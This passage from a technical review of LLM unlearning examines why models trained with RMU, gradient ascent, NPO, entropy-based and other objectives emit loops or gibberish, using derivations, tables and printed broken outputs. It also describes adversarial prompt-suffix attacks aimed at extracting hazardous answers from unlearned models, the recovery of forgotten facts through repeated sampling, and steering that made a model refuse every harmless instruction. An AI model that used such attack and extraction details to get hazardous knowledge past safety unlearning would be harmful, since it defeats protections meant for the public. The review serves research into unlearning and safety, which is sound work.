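The derivation supports a somewhat different conclusion, that complete steering makes the logits less random from one position to the next. The term $W g(cu)$ is the same for every prompt and position, so all the randomness comes from the error. As steering improves, the error shrinks and the logits become constant. Dang and colleagues also argue that a larger *c* could add randomness, because the variance of *cu* grows with *c*². But RMU draws *u* only once, so this variance describes differences between separately trained models, not variation between tokens in one model.

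The error does matter for greedy decoding. Suppose the top token leads its nearest rival by 1 logit on average, and the error in that lead has a standard deviation of 0.25. The rival then overtakes it about three times in 100,000. This rises to 2% of the time at a standard deviation of 0.5, and 16% at 1. With dozens of close rivals, the top token would change far more often. Greedy decoding can therefore produce a string of different words if the errors are about as large as the gaps between the leading logits. Varied gibberish under greedy decoding points to incomplete steering, because the ranking would stay the same if steering were complete.

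The error also depends on the context rather than varying randomly at each step, so the same context always gives the same error. Once an answer starts to repeat itself, successive contexts are similar, and their errors presumably are too. That would favour a loop even in a model that began with varied words.

To test their account, Dang and colleagues posed 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity to Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. They generated 30 tokens per question with greedy decoding and recorded the highest logit at each step. In the original model, these values were widely spread. After RMU, they followed a narrower, roughly normal distribution with a lower peak.

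The narrowing is good evidence that the output depended less on context than before. If steering were complete, the highest logit would be the same at every step and the distribution would be a single spike. The remaining spread means that steering was incomplete, and its normal shape matches the theory's prediction for small errors around a fixed point. Greedy decoding may also have contributed to the narrowing, because a repetition loop makes successive steps alike.

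The lower peak logit is weaker evidence of low confidence. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the highest logit alone doesn't determine the top token's probability. In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 5, 0 and 0 give the top token a probability of 0.99, while logits of 8, 7.5 and 7.5 give it only 0.45. A lower top logit may go with a flatter distribution, but confirming this would require the full distribution or its entropy. Sampling produces unrelated words only if the distribution is flat.

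Dang and colleagues also measured the cosine between *u* and the activations on forget text. It rose with *c*, and most texts had a cosine near 1 at the larger values of *c*. Even at a cosine of 0.99, an activation of length 6.5 has a component of about 0.9 at right angles to *u*, which may carry information about the context that later layers can use. Because the activations were averaged over whole texts, the cosines are also weak evidence about differences between positions.

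### Collapse and statistical independence

In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues connected RMU to forgetting more exactly. They considered two quantities at a random position in the forget set: the activation from which the model predicts the next token, and the token that actually comes next. If the two are statistically independent, the activation carries no information about that token. They measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which, for the kernels they use, is zero exactly when the two are independent.

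They proved that a small RMU loss forces this measure to be small. Let *D* be the average squared distance between the activations and *cu*, $p_{\max}$ the share of the most common next token in a batch, and σ a fixed scale for comparing activations. For the Gaussian kernel they use, the result becomes

$$\text{HSIC} \le p_{\max}\,\frac{D}{\sigma^2}$$

As the activations approach the target, *D* goes to zero, and so does the dependence. Another theorem in the paper limits what the model can still reproduce. The share of positions where the model's top token is correct can exceed the share expected from guessing, which is about 1% on TOFU, by at most a model-dependent factor times the square root of the HSIC.

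The inequality applies to activations in the final layer, whereas RMU usually steers a middle layer. If every activation in the middle layer were exactly *cu*, the result would carry over to the final layer, since identical inputs give identical outputs. But later layers could amplify any small differences that remain, and the bound doesn't rule this out.

Independence also doesn't imply broken text. It concerns the next word of the forgotten text, and a model can have no information about that word and still answer the prompt fluently. For example, a model asked about an invented author's parents could give them any two plausible occupations. RMU reaches independence in the most extreme way, by making all the activations the same. Shkabrii and colleagues designed their own method, PINT, to reduce the dependence directly in the final layer and leave the activations otherwise free to differ.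 After PINT had removed two TOFU authors, a model described one author's father as an actor instead of a florist, and the mother as a professor of literature instead of a game developer.

They compared RMU and PINT on 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major. The goal was to make Llama 3.2 1B forget the occupations of 256 people but keep their majors. Both methods brought accuracy on the occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but RMU also cut accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT left it at 97%. Tuning RMU's layers and other settings did not close the gap. This result would be expected if RMU had pushed the activations for all questions about the same person to nearly the same point, regardless of which fact was requested. The test scored a choice among eight single-word answers, so it did not measure loops or random words in free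 text.

### What the printed answers look like

A clean test of the prediction would run one RMU model on several forget prompts and show its answers under both greedy decoding and plain sampling. Published samples fall far short of this, but some still rule out complete steering.

Fan and colleagues' RMU answer about viruses, "it is not the way it is added by someone", is one of these. If the next-token distribution had been fixed, greedy decoding would have repeated a single token, and independent sampling would almost never have produced word order this close to grammatical. With either decoding method, the later layers must have had access to at least the last few words. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that an RMU version of Zephyr-7B answers instructions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity with gibberish, but that description is too vague to show which kind of failure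 occurred.

The two samples in the first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* come from CUT, applied to Yi-34B, a model trained mainly on English and Chinese. They are answers to prompts under attack. An algorithm had added a string of nonsense to each prompt and spent 2,500 steps adjusting it to make the model give a hazardous answer. The paper does not state the decoding rule. To the cybersecurity prompt, the model replied:

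> It are an, and are part of the... It happen, and errors are...

The answer then begins again with "It are an". The paper prints the reply to the biology prompt as corrupted characters, which decode to Chinese. The decoded text is mostly commas and very common words, including the word for "is" twice in a row, and it ends with the word for "can" three times.

Both replies mix the two failures. Each reply repeats itself, and the words are common ones, as expected if the later layers had fallen back on overall token frequencies. But "part of the" and, later in the English reply, "errors are mistakes" are ordinary word sequences that depend on the words before them. The replies are also in different languages, so the two prompts can't have led to the same distribution. This is less surprising for CUT than for RMU, because CUT's target keeps the original activation, which differs between prompts.

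The nonsense in the prompts probably did not cause the broken replies. The same attack on the original Yi-34B took fewer than 50 steps, and that model answered in fluent English with similar nonsense in its prompt. Dang and colleagues argue that such attacks fail on RMU models because the activations collapse. The algorithm searches for prompt changes that make the wanted answer more likely, and if every prompt leads to the same activation, no change makes any difference. This reasoning is sound for complete steering, but an attack can evidently fail without complete collapse, since the failed attack in the first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* was on a CUT model, where the target moves with the prompt.

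PINT provides a useful contrast, since it aims for independence without collapse. Shkabrii and colleagues scored greedy answers, and the ones they print are presumably the same. After they had removed 20 TOFU authors at a moderate strength, they asked the model about common themes in one author's books. It answered:

> au, su, reader, dis inquirin' 'bout themes uichean books ja doon vin Marhum

This output is closer to random-token gibberish than any quoted so far from a gradient ascent or NPO model. It apparently came from greedy decoding, so random words don't prove that an output was sampled. The prompt still influenced the output, since "themes", "books" and, a little later, part of the author's name all come from the question. Other answers at the same strength were mostly readable.

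At a higher strength, the PINT model mostly gave empty answers. This would happen if the end marker ranked first for every question. Under greedy decoding, a fixed distribution produces a loop unless its top token is the end marker, which stops the output. Every training answer in TOFU is short and ends with this marker, which may make a damaged model more likely to produce it. An empty answer would then be the same failure as a loop, except that the top token is the end marker. A loop detector would miss it, and so would token entropy, which is undefined for a text with no tokens.

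Steering seems to keep the damage closer to its target than gradient ascent does. *The WMDP Benchmark* used GPT-4 to score conversations on everyday subjects. Zephyr-7B scored 7.33 before unlearning and 7.20 after CUT, but 1.00, the lowest possible score, after the method of Yao and colleagues, which builds on gradient ascent. The comparison is a little unfair to that method, which its designers made for questions and answers, not whole documents. CUT also affected neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on virology questions in MMLU fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, though accuracy on college biology fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%.

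### A meaningful vector in place of the random one

If RMU models write nonsense because their target is random, a non-random target should prevent it. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with directions that each represent a concept. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the activations from two groups of prompts that differ in that concept, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and used the classifier's weights as the direction.

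Their method also differs from RMU by adding to the activation on forget text instead of replacing it. The training target is the original activation plus *c* times the concept vector. The added vector can still obscure the original signal. In a control that used a random vector instead, the new activations had a cosine of only 0.11 with the old ones. If the training reached its target and the two vectors are at right angles, the added part was about nine times as long as the original activation, so the context was still present but faint.

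The random vector has to stay fixed here as well. Drawing a new one at every step lowered accuracy on WMDP only from 54.4% to 53.1%, while a fixed vector lowered it to 26.5%. A squared loss with a changing target is smallest at the average of the targets. Random directions average out to roughly zero, so the original activation gives the lowest loss.

Models unlearned with a concept vector took on the chosen behaviour. In the first two rows below, the models saw inputs such as "Japan" with no hint to give a capital or a past tense. The other rows show the share of harmless instructions a model refused and the share of English openings it continued at least partly in French.

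| Behaviour and model | Before unlearning | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country, Mistral-7B | 11.9% | 7.7% | 70.4% |
| Past tense of a verb, Zephyr-7B | 1.8% | 1.6% | 27.2% |
| Refusing harmless instructions, Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100.0% |
| Writing French, Zephyr-7B | 22% | 23% | 51% |

In all four cases, accuracy on WMDP fell to between 26% and 32%, so unlearning with the concept vectors worked about as well as with the random ones.

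These results make it likely that the target vector shapes what the model writes, but they come from ordinary prompts. When a model refuses every harmless instruction, its target is affecting outputs far outside the forget set, despite the retain term. For the hazardous subjects, where RMU models produce gibberish, *Beyond forgetting* reports only multiple-choice accuracy, so it is still unknown whether a concept vector would give readable answers there.

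The rate of invalid answers in a test on film reviews comes closest to measuring broken output. The models had to label each review as positive or negative, and any other answer counted as invalid.

| Model and reviews | Random vector | Sentiment vector |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, negative reviews | 6.1% | 11.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, positive reviews | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B, negative reviews | 0.5% | 12.1% |
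| Mistral-7B, positive reviews | 93.2% | 1.2% |

Only the last row looks like strong evidence against random vectors. The sentiment vector gave more invalid answers in two of the other rows, and the rates were nearly equal in the third. The two Mistral rows come from separately trained models, and the one with 93.2% invalid answers had also lost more general knowledge, scoring 51.3% on MMLU against 55.9%. The matching sentiment model scored just as low on MMLU, at 51.2%, and still gave valid answers, so general damage doesn't fully explain the result, but a single unlucky run could.

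In theory, a better target can't produce fluent text by itself. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" needs a different token at each step, and a fixed distribution can't supply them in order. If RMU replaced every activation with the same vector, greedy decoding would give a loop or an empty answer even if that vector represented refusal. The model might repeat "sorry" instead of, say, the comma it would repeat with a random vector. Fluent text requires some information about the context to pass through the steered layer, either because the method adds to the activations instead of replacing them or because steering is incomplete. Under complete steering, the method causes the gibberish and the target only determines which tokens appear, but under partial steering the target could determine whether the output is a readable refusal or a jumble of common words.

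Other work suggests the same. *Beyond forgetting* describes a 2025 method by Shen and colleagues that steers forget prompts towards the activations of questions about fictitious things. An ordinary model can't answer such questions but responds to them in normal sentences, and Shen and colleagues argue that the steered model does the same. Separating the effect of the steering method from that of the target vector would take four models trained on the same forget set, with a random or a meaningful vector that either replaces the activation or is added to it. If replacement produced loops with both vectors under greedy decoding, while addition produced readable text only with the meaningful one, both the method and the target would be contributing to the failure.

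## Unlearning objectives that set the entropy directly

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU change the entropy of the next-token distribution only as a side effect. A few other objectives raise or lower it directly, which makes it possible to test whether entropy determines how an unlearned model fails. If it does, a model trained towards high entropy should produce random tokens, and one trained towards low entropy should loop.

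### A loss with an end point

Yuan and colleagues wanted an untargeted objective that defines what the model should become. They chose a network with random weights, which knows nothing about the forget set and, in their account, guesses evenly among all tokens. Their maximum-entropy loss is the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one over the *K* tokens of the vocabulary, averaged over the positions of a forget-set text:

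$$L_{\text{ME}} = \operatorname{mean}_t \sum_v p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{1/K} = \log K - \operatorname{mean}_t H_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the distribution at position *t*, computed with natural logarithms. The loss is at most log *K*, about 10.4 for Llama 2, and at least zero, which it reaches when all the logits are equal. Gradient ascent has no such end point, and the NPO loss approaches its minimum only as the answer's probability approaches zero.

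The derivative with respect to a single logit shows why this loss prevents squeezing. If training could adjust the logits directly, one step would change the logit of token *j* by

$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\,p_j\,(\log p_j + H)$$

A token's logit falls if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ and rises if it is below. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.36. One step with η = 1 lowers the target's probability to 0.50 and raises the runner-up's to 0.31. If the runner-up later rose above the threshold, the loss would lower its logit too, whereas gradient ascent would keep raising it.

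In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) also object to gradient ascent because the ordinary prediction loss is an upper bound on a measure of error. A small loss therefore guarantees few errors, but a large loss doesn't guarantee many. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues' run, in which harmful replies persisted despite a very high loss.

### Token entropy on retained questions

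Yuan and colleagues compared their maximum-entropy loss with the older losses on a Llama 2 chat model trained on TOFU. They ran every method for five passes over the forget set, with a batch size of 32 and the same learning rate. They applied the maximum-entropy loss to both the questions and the answers, and added it with a weight of 0.1 to the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

They measured token entropy, the variety of tokens in a finished text, only on the retain set (the questions the model should still answer), because they expected random content in answers to the forgotten questions. The table gives the averages. The last row is for direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer.

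| Method | 2 authors removed | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy, retain training | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| DPO, retain training | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "work work work" answer about the Eiffel Tower comes from a model that had unlearned ten authors through gradient ascent with retain training. The answer got full marks on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, because it contains "Paris". Yuan and colleagues introduced token entropy to catch such cases. The answer seems typical of the model, whose token entropy averaged 0.10 on questions about world facts, even though its replies contained 41% of the words in the correct answers. The correct answers are very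 short, so roughly four in ten replies probably gave the right answer and most of these then looped.

The same method scored 0.86 when 20 authors were removed. That run lasted about 62 steps instead of 31, and the retain term apparently reversed some of the damage during the extra steps. Utility also partly recovered when training on the ten-author task ran longer. Whether this method appears to cause loops therefore depends on when training stops.

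The score of exactly 0.00 could come from a repetition loop or a one-token answer. The formula divides by the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is zero for a one-token answer, so a program may record such an answer as 0. The model's printed answers are a single word, close to the Serbian for "chronology", rather than a loop.

NPO's output became steadily more repetitive as the forget set grew. Asked about a romance author from Jamaica, the model with the KL penalty kept repeating "The romance genre is not well-represented". This loop is in grammatical English, so it is a milder failure than "at at at". The DPO models scored 1.00 because they answered nearly everything with a refusal such as "I'm not sure", which repeats no tokens but is useless as an answer.

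### Both failures from one objective

The maximum-entropy model answered the question about the Jamaican author correctly and in a normal sentence. On forgotten questions its text broke down completely, but not in a consistent way. Asked for the parents' occupations of an author named Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the model gave the original answer after one pass over the forget set. After two passes it wrote:

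> CTRLpioletotoentertainrongovernMENT occupations of Hs Maxwelllderasserrtuempel terROR

The output continues with the Chinese word for "error" and a run of neighbouring keyboard letters. After three, four and five passes, the output mixed Cyrillic, Latin and other scripts. This is the clearest random-token gibberish in the unlearning papers discussed here, and the entropy account predicts it.

However, a model from the same 20-author task repeated one Cyrillic letter, Љ, hundreds of times when asked for the book titles of another forgotten author. The same letter appears once in the gibberish about the parents after five passes. The same objective therefore produced both repetition and gibberish on one forget set, and may have done so in the same model.

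Yuan and colleagues also asked the question about book titles to a network with random weights, which is the model their loss is meant to imitate. It repeated "depois", Portuguese for "after", until the output ended. The decoding rule must have been greedy or close to it, since plain sampling from a nearly uniform distribution would almost never pick the same token twice in a row. The result matches the earlier hypothetical example, in which "at" repeats throughout the output despite having a probability of only 0.03.

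When the next-token distribution is nearly uniform, as under RMU, greedy decoding loops unless the small differences between logits vary with the context. The gibberish about the parents did vary with its context, since it contains a piece of the word "occupations" from the question after every pass. The model evidently still copied some text from the prompt, which may have kept that output from settling into a loop.

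TOFU's test of forgetting counts a p-value above 0.05 as success. The model would have met this threshold after two passes, with a p-value of 0.29, even though it was writing "CTRLpioletoto". The test uses only the probabilities of given answers, so it can't detect broken text.

### Flattening only the likeliest tokens

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, argue that suppressing a target need not raise entropy at all, because its probability may simply move to a synonym. They assume that the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. In that case the entropy after the target has gone is just the entropy of the alternatives among themselves, $H_{\text{alt}}$. If the target started with probability *p*, and *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, total entropy rises only when

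$$H_{\text{alt}} > \frac{h(p)}{p}$$

In the four-token example, the right-hand side is 1.62 bits and the entropy of the alternatives is only 1.30 bits, so suppressing the target lowers the total entropy from 1.49 bits to 1.30. If the target instead has probability 0.90 and there are thirty weak alternatives, the right-hand side is 0.52 bits and the entropy of the alternatives is almost 5 bits, so the total rises. Zhai and colleagues are right that suppression doesn't guarantee a rise in entropy, but the fall they warn of requires a few strong alternatives. Their assumption also understates the problem for gradient ascent, which widens the ratios between the remaining tokens' probabilities.

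Their method, PALU, flattens part of the distribution instead. It takes the *K* tokens that the original model ranked highest at a position and pulls their logits towards a common value *c*:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} (z_i - c)^2$$

PALU applies this only to the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, such as a name or an occupation. A KL term keeps the probabilities of the answer's ordinary words near their original values, and the rest of the phrase gets no direct training. Zhai and colleagues chose *K* = 5,000 and saw little gain from larger values. With *K* = 1, model utility fell to about 0.0001. They attribute this to probability moving to synonyms, but that would explain incomplete forgetting better than it explains the loss of unrelated abilities.

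The value *c* is the mean logit over the whole vocabulary. If training fully succeeded, the 5,000 most likely tokens would end up with average logits, and tokens that the original model had ranked just below them could become the most likely. This may explain why two of the six printed answers contain an unexpected "everybody's" where the forgotten fact should be, as in "his father was a everybody's friend" (slightly paraphrased). The sentences are otherwise normal, and the other four answers have no such out-of-place word.

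Another method, TPO, which suppresses the sensitive tokens instead of flattening the distribution, did worse in the same comparison. It left fragments such as "==>xsd<=" and the German library term "Gemeinsame Normdatei" in the middle of readable sentences. So stray random tokens can also come from an objective that does not aim for high entropy. In both methods, the text becomes readable again after the altered positions.

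### The same objectives on two models

Zhai and colleagues used a gibberish classifier to score the fluency of answers to forgotten questions. One of their baselines is the method of Entesari and colleagues, which Zhai and colleagues describe as maximizing entropy over the full vocabulary. The method actually flattens the logits towards a uniform distribution without computing the entropy. It also treats retention as a constraint, raising the weight of the retain loss whenever that loss exceeds a set limit.

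The table covers the removal of ten TOFU authors. The figure in brackets is the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that the model still predicts correctly.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.85 (1.00) |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.89 (0.67) | 0.89 (0.62) |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 (0.64) | 0.80 (0.72) |
| NPO | 0.81 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.68) |
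| Full-vocabulary flattening | 0.48 (0.65) | 0.81 (0.66) |
| PALU | 0.81 (0.59) | 0.87 (0.65) |

On Llama 2, full-vocabulary flattening cut fluency almost in half, and gradient difference reduced it much further. On Llama 3.1, neither method lowered fluency by more than about 0.05. For flattening, the amount of forgetting can't explain the difference between the models, because the bracketed figures are nearly the same for both. The choice of objective alone therefore doesn't reliably predict what kind of text a model will write after training on it.

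The cause of the gap is less clear. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary four times as large and had much more training, but the strength of unlearning may also have differed. Zhai and colleagues searched over three learning rates and four retain weights for every method but don't report which they chose. The classifier also can't distinguish loops from random words, so the 0.48 could reflect either.

A model can have a very flat distribution and still rank the right token first, in which case greedy decoding gives readable text. The bracketed figures suggest this possibility, since the flattening method left the right token ranked first at about two thirds of the positions, close to the share for a retrained model. Nobody reported the entropy the two models reached, so Llama 3.1 may have stayed far from uniform, or it may have become flat while keeping a sensible ranking.

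### Adding a term that lowers entropy

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, aimed to lower entropy instead, because an unlearned model that doesn't output a fact under greedy decoding may still output it when a user samples many answers. They added the average entropy of the model's output distribution on forget-set answers to the NPO loss, so that training would lower this entropy and leave fewer different answers to sample. A small term of the opposite sign kept answers to retained questions varied.

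They tested this on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, drawing 1,024 answers per question. As the weight on the entropy term grew, the variation among answers to forgotten questions approached zero. Part of this drop may come from an extra rule that set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence exceeded 0.9. Utility hardly changed. With 20 authors removed, it was 0.503 without the entropy term and 0.492 with the term at full weight.

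This low-entropy model probably answered many of the forgotten questions in sentences, which would be evidence against low entropy causing loops. Scholten and colleagues print no answers, but the model's greedy answers recovered about 20% of the reference wording on average, against 22% for plain NPO. A loop of one unusual word would score close to zero, and even a loop of "the" would match only a few words of a typical answer. Because the 20% is an average, some of the answers could still have been loops.

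*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method on Llama 3.2 1B. About 25% of the model's greedy answers still implied the true answer, which a loop could hardly do, and it scored slightly higher than plain NPO on retained questions. This is weak evidence that low entropy leaves text readable, because the model's entropy was probably not low. With untruncated sampling at a temperature of 1, the chance of at least one revealing answer rose from 25% with one sample to 76% with 128. A model with almost no entropy would give nearly the same answer every time, so the chance would barely rise. The learning rate was a tenth of the one Scholten and colleagues used, so the entropy term may have had little effect.

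The entropy term may even have worked against forgetting. Lowering entropy reverses the sign of the logit change derived above, so the term raises the logit of any token whose probability is above $e^{-H}$. At the start of training, these tokens usually include the one NPO is trying to suppress. This could be why the model with the entropy term revealed more than plain NPO, 25% against 21% for a single sample.

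### Why entropy alone is not enough

Temperature isolates the effect of entropy better than any of these objectives, because it changes entropy without changing the ranking of tokens. Greedy decoding therefore produces the same text however much the entropy changes, so entropy alone can't cause either failure in greedy text.

Under plain sampling, entropy near the maximum at every position is enough to cause random-token gibberish, because no token is much more likely than any other and the text can't stay grammatical. More moderate entropy may not cause gibberish if the likely tokens all fit the context. Low entropy only makes sampled text resemble greedy text, which can be a loop or a good sentence. A TOFU model reciting a memorized answer, for example, has very low entropy and doesn't loop.

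The maximum-entropy loss causes gibberish in this sense, but the Љ and "depois" outputs show that greedy decoding can turn the same flat distributions into a loop. No published result shows an entropy-lowering term causing loops on its own. Gradient ascent probably causes loops because it also makes the same token the most likely one in many contexts, which an entropy term applied separately at each position does not directly encourage.

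## What each failure shows about the damage inside the model

The kind of broken text an unlearned model produces does not reliably show where the damage is. Two models can produce the same broken text even though one may process the question normally and lose the answer only in its last layers, while the other may lose information about the question halfway through its layers.

The late-damage hypothesis, as it may be called, is that a repetition loop comes from a shift near the output that favours one token and leaves the model's internal features intact. Features are patterns in the activations that represent something about the text, such as a name or a topic. The middle-damage hypothesis is that random words come from scrambled features in the middle layers, which the later layers can't decode. Shankar and colleagues conclude in their survey that gradient ascent leaves the underlying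 representations largely intact, which supports part of the late-damage hypothesis.

An example shows how much a late shift alone could explain. Suppose unlearning left every feature in the model unchanged and only raised the logit of "at" by 10 at every position. The odds of "at" would rise about 22,000 times. Where "at" had a probability of 0.0001, it would now have 0.69, and greedy decoding would choose it. Where it had a probability of one in a million, it would now have about 0.02, and most of the sentence would survive with an occasional stray "at".

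The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Test | Late damage, loops | Middle damage, random words |
|---|---|---|
| Retained questions | The loop token intrudes into otherwise sensible answers | Answers lose their connection to the question wherever the scrambling occurs |
| Layer-by-layer readings | Words related to the question appear until the last layers | Related words disappear from the damaged layer onwards |
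| Brief further training | Fast recovery, even with unrelated text | Slow or incomplete recovery |

Neither hypothesis holds in every case. Raising the temperature produces random words even though it changes only the last step of the computation. Complete steering by RMU scrambles a middle layer, but greedy decoding then produces a loop or an empty answer. The hypotheses could still describe what usually happens in unlearned models.

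### Layer readings of an "at" loop

A layer reading converts a middle layer's activation into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the ReLearn study, Xu and colleagues took these readings at the end of a prompt about a man's mailing address. In the original model, the readings included general words such as "address" and "location", as well as "Colomb", which comes from the memorised answer. In the NPO model, "address" appeared before layer 20, but "at" replaced it after that layer. The model then wrote "at" repeatedly, as the gradient ascent model did.

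Xu and colleagues also measured how far each layer's distribution was from the final layer's. The distance changed gradually in the original model and abruptly in the gradient ascent and NPO models.

These readings partly fit the late-damage hypothesis, because the NPO model evidently identified the prompt as being about an address. But "at" became dominant with about twelve of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers remaining. Xu and colleagues associate the deeper layers with recalling memorised facts and only the last few with choosing the next token. By that account, the failure began during recall, earlier than the hypothesis suggests.

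A reading shows the layer where "at" becomes visible, which may be well after the layer whose weights caused it. The prompt is also a poor test, since "at" is a fairly natural word in a sentence about an address. The study has no reading from a model that writes random words, which would be the obvious comparison.

Another analysis in the study traced the strongest connections between positions and layers. At a low threshold, the original, gradient ascent and NPO models had similar connections. At a higher threshold, the original model had none, while the other two still had some tied to the wording of questions, such as "How does" and "background". This could help explain why loops spread to retained questions, which have the same form.

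Some of the damage was repairable. Xu and colleagues trained the NPO model further on the vague, readable answers from their own method. Its language quality and its score on retained knowledge both improved significantly, though the knowledge score stayed below that of a model trained on those answers from the start. They conclude that NPO had done some damage to the knowledge itself, which more training might or might not have repaired.

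### Why multiple-choice scores survive

Three volunteers rated answers from the ReLearn study's models on a scale with a maximum of 5. Xu and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Relevance | Fluency | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.00 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.04 | 1.02 | 44.2% | 18.6% |
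| NPO | 1.22 | 1.18 | 44.3% | 18.0% |
| ReLearn | 4.72 | 4.90 | 44.9% | 19.6% |

The gradient ascent model got nearly the lowest possible rating for fluency but kept about 95% of the original model's margin over guessing on MMLU.

This is possible because the usual scoring program for multiple-choice questions compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and picks the highest. In the example above, a higher logit for "at" lowers the probabilities of all four letters by the same factor, so their order stays the same. A model could give "at" a probability of 0.999 and still get full marks, although it would write "at" if asked to answer.

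Fan and colleagues examined the logits of models that had unlearned hazardous biology. On questions from that subject, the NPO model gave the four answer letters nearly identical logits, far below those of its four most likely tokens, which were meaningless. The RMU model kept the letters' logits in about their original range but changed their order. Both models chose the same wrong letter on the question about viruses quoted earlier, so the difference in damage was not visible from the multiple-choice result.

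Multiple-choice tests can still detect damage if it is broad enough. The same NPO model scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for the RMU model, so its general knowledge was worse. Fan and colleagues found a much larger gap on tasks that require the model to write its answer.

The ReLearn comparison varies both the subject and the format of the questions. The ratings apparently cover answers about the private details the models were meant to forget, while MMLU covers unrelated subjects in a different format. GSM8K helps separate the effects of subject and format, because it covers unrelated material but requires a model to write out its solution. The gradient ascent model did almost as well as the original on GSM8K, so it could still write on unrelated subjects. However, a program that extracts the final number from a solution might not detect a loop after it.

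The same model scored only 1.44 for fluency on retained questions, which resemble the forgotten ones. The shift towards "at" must therefore depend on the prompt rather than being constant, so the model must still have features that distinguish a question about a person from a mathematics problem. This supports the claim that early features survive, but it also means the damage includes a learned response to those features, and that response may not be near the output.

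### Recovery and internal change in "Unlearning Isn't Deletion"

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied recovery and internal change together in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They removed scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, and mathematics problems from Qwen 2.5 7B. They used six main methods: gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with retain training, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, NPO alone, NPO with a KL penalty, and random labels. The random-label method trains the model to predict random tokens instead of the correct ones, which pushes its predictions towards a uniform distribution. The mathematics problems had no well-defined retain set, so the researchers used only gradient ascent alone, NPO alone and random labels for them.

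Xu, Yue and colleagues gave some models a single unlearning request and others up to 100 in succession. They then trained the unlearned models briefly on the forget set, on retained text or on unrelated text, using no more data than the unlearning requests had covered. They counted a collapse as reversible if this training almost restored the original accuracy on the forget set.

They used four kinds of measurement to compare the models internally:

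- PCA similarity is the cosine between the main direction of variation in a layer's activations before and after unlearning.
- PCA shift tracks how far the layer's average activation has moved, in the plane of the original model's two main directions. The average of this distance over all layers is the mean PCA distance.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs before and after unlearning. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the pattern is unchanged.
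- Fisher information, estimated from squared gradients, shows how sensitive the loss is to each parameter.

The activations barely changed after a single unlearning request. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. Training on the forget set restored most models to within about three points of the original.

The results varied much more after 100 requests. Each cell below gives Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set after unlearning, then after further training on that set. The original accuracy was again 78.9%.

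| Method | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9.1%; 80.0% | 0.0%; 2.1% |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 3.6%; 81.2% | 9.7%; 2.2% |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 9.1%; 81.1% | 9.0%; 1.7% |
| NPO | 51.0%; 82.7% | 37.8%; 57.0% |
| NPO, KL penalty | 77.6%; 83.8% | 64.3%; 60.7% |
| Random labels | 0.1%; 80.8% | 0.0%; 4.3% |

At the lower rate, gradient ascent and random labels both destroyed the model's accuracy, and further training restored it completely. At the higher rate, the same methods caused a collapse that further training did not repair. Accuracy on retained text followed the same pattern. Under gradient ascent at the lower rate, it fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, then returned to 65.0% with further training.

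The internal measurements matched this division. For gradient ascent at the lower rate, the mean PCA distance on forget-set text fell from 11.5 after unlearning to 1.4 after further training. At the higher rate, it fell only from 133 to 105. The distances on retained text were nearly as large at both rates, so the damage was hardly targeted. CKA recovered at the lower rate but stayed low at the higher one.

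Xu, Yue and colleagues attribute the reversible collapse to the output's sensitivity. A small change to the final layers can move the logits enough to ruin accuracy while the features behind them remain, as in the example with "at". Stronger training changes many layers, and the changes compound as each layer passes altered activations to the next.

This is good evidence that a model's accuracy can collapse without the model losing its features. It is also evidence against a simple link between the kind of text a model produces and how deep the damage is. The random-label method trains the model toward a flat distribution, which produces random words when sampled, yet the model recovered fully at the lower rate. Gradient ascent, the usual source of loops, caused lasting damage at the higher rate. The strength of training mattered more than the choice between these two objectives. But these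 results are accuracy scores, so we have to guess from other experiments which models would have looped.

### What recovery can and can't establish

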